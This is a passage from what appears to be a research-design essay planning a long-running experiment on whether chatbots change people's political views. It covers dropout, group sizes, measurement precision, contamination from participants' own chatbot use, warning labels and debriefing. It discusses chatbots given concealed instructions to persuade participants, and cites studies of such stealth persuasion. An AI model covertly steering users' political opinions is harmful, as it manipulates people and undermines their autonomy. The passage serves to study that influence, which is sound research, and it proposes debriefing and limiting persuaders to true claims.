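Some participants will drop out. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports that 2,566 of 3,160 people completed the last survey, a loss of 19 percent. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) also lost 19 percent of their 5,432 participants between two surveys less than a month apart. It is reasonable to assume a 30 percent loss over three months, which raises the numbers to recruit to about 1,260 and 1,380 people per group.

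The deliberation group needs more recruits because its members influence one another. With discussion groups of 13 and the same assumption as for the Dallas poll, it needs 1 + 12 × 0.1 = 2.2 times as many, or about 3,030. The other five groups need 1,380 each, which brings the total to about 9,900. Having half of the two main groups wait for the briefing would add another 2,760.

The standard deviation of 15 may be too low. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a persuasion experiment with 1,500 people, and its margins of error imply a standard deviation of about 19 points after adjustment, if its three groups were equally large. At 19 points, the two requirements rise to about 1,420 and 1,550 people who complete the study. Adjusting for more background information about participants may not improve precision much, since DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived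 Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, gained very little from it once they had adjusted for people's first answers.

Asking several questions about the same policy is more promising. If the leftover variation in answers to three such questions has a correlation of 0.4, the average of the three answers has a standard deviation of just under 15 points.

The hardest part is measuring how much of a small gap remains after the briefing. If the gap is 2 points beforehand, showing that half of it remains requires detecting a 1-point gap, which takes about 3,500 people per group. The opposed chatbots make this easier because they push their groups in different directions, which makes the initial gap larger.

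### What would still be uncertain?

Even a perfect version of this experiment would not show what happened to Dana herself. Researchers can detect some changes that averages hide by comparing the whole spread of opinions in each group. But the two spreads could match even if individuals had swapped places within them.

If people in the comparison group use AI themselves, they can still appear to be catching up on their own. Suppose 20 percent of them ask their own chatbot about the driving charge during the three months, and each conversation has a lasting effect of 10 points. The comparison group's average then rises by 2 points, and a 10-point gap shrinks to 8. Leaving those people out of the analysis would make the two groups less comparable, because people who ask a chatbot about local politics differ from people who don't.

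Liu and colleagues prohibited participants from using search engines or AI tools, which is possible during a short quiz. A six-month ban would be hard to enforce, and people who kept to it would no longer be living normally. As more people use chatbots, the experiment increasingly measures the effect of one more conversation on someone who already has many.

Researchers also have to decide what to tell participants, because people react differently when they know a chatbot is trying to persuade them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a label that only identified the chatbot as AI made practically no difference, but disclosing its intent to persuade reduced its effect by 6.8 points. DiGiuseppe and Robison told some people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, which cut its effect on their economic misconceptions by 28 percent. These people wrote more and argued back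 rather than withdrawing from the conversation.

If researchers warned only the two groups with persuaders, they couldn't separate the warning's effect from that of the instructions. They could instead give everyone the same honest but vague description, as Liu and colleagues did when they told participants that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful". But that would make people warier of the default assistant than they are at home, so the experiment might underestimate the assistant's everyday influence.

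Researchers who hide the persuaders' instructions have to reveal them later. The briefing gives people the other side after three months instead of six, and a corrective conversation can follow the final survey. But if 30 percent of participants drop out, about 830 people who talked with a persuader will leave without hearing any of this. Researchers should still send them the correction, but many won't open it, so the persuaders should also be limited to true claims.
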